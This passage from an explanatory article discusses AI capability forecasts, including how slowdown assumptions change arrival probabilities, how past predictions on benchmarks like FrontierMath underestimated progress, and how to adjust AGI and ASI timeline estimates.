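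These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which the forecasters made explicit in August. Other people's forecasts usually allow for a slowdown, so the two aren't directly comparable. For example, if TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past then, the chance that it actually arrives before 2028 is 35%.

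### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

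Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also underestimated how fast AI would improve. He predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He says he made his early errors because he expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow partway back to the old trend, and because he did not realize that on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

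The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November, about 28 years before the forecast date. Respondents to the same survey forecast that machines would do every task better than workers by 2042, so they were badly wrong about one of the tasks included in their forecast for human-level AI.

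Forecasts made one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on tests of computer use and software engineering. They were furthest off on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. These errors were also underestimates, but much smaller than those in the earlier mathematics forecasts.

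Todd's results are a good reason to consider earlier dates for abilities that tests can measure. They are weaker evidence about the skills AI will acquire last, which determine when it meets a definition that covers every task. Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Astral Codex Ten separately forecasts the delay between AI being able to do jobs and actually doing them, giving only a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Someone who judges AGI or ASI by its economic effects should therefore expect later dates than someone who judges it by test scores.

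Nobody can yet score a forecast of the time from AGI to ASI, but a forecaster who has underestimated the pace of progress should correct both dates. Suppose a forecast puts AGI six years away and ASI nine, and progress turns out to be 1.5 times as fast throughout. AGI then arrives in four years and ASI in six, so the interval shrinks from three years to two. Correcting only the AGI date would make the interval appear to grow to five years.

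The correction may need revising soon. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI development. In November, it estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both estimates could be right because they measure different things, but a forecaster using only the first would have moved the dates in the opposite direction from one using only the second.

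Forecasters can also adjust their range of intervals to account for things their model leaves out. In the August update, Brendan Halstead capped the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the model's simulated futures, because the model omits AI's help in designing and making chips. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulated futures, in case AI research has unforeseen delays.
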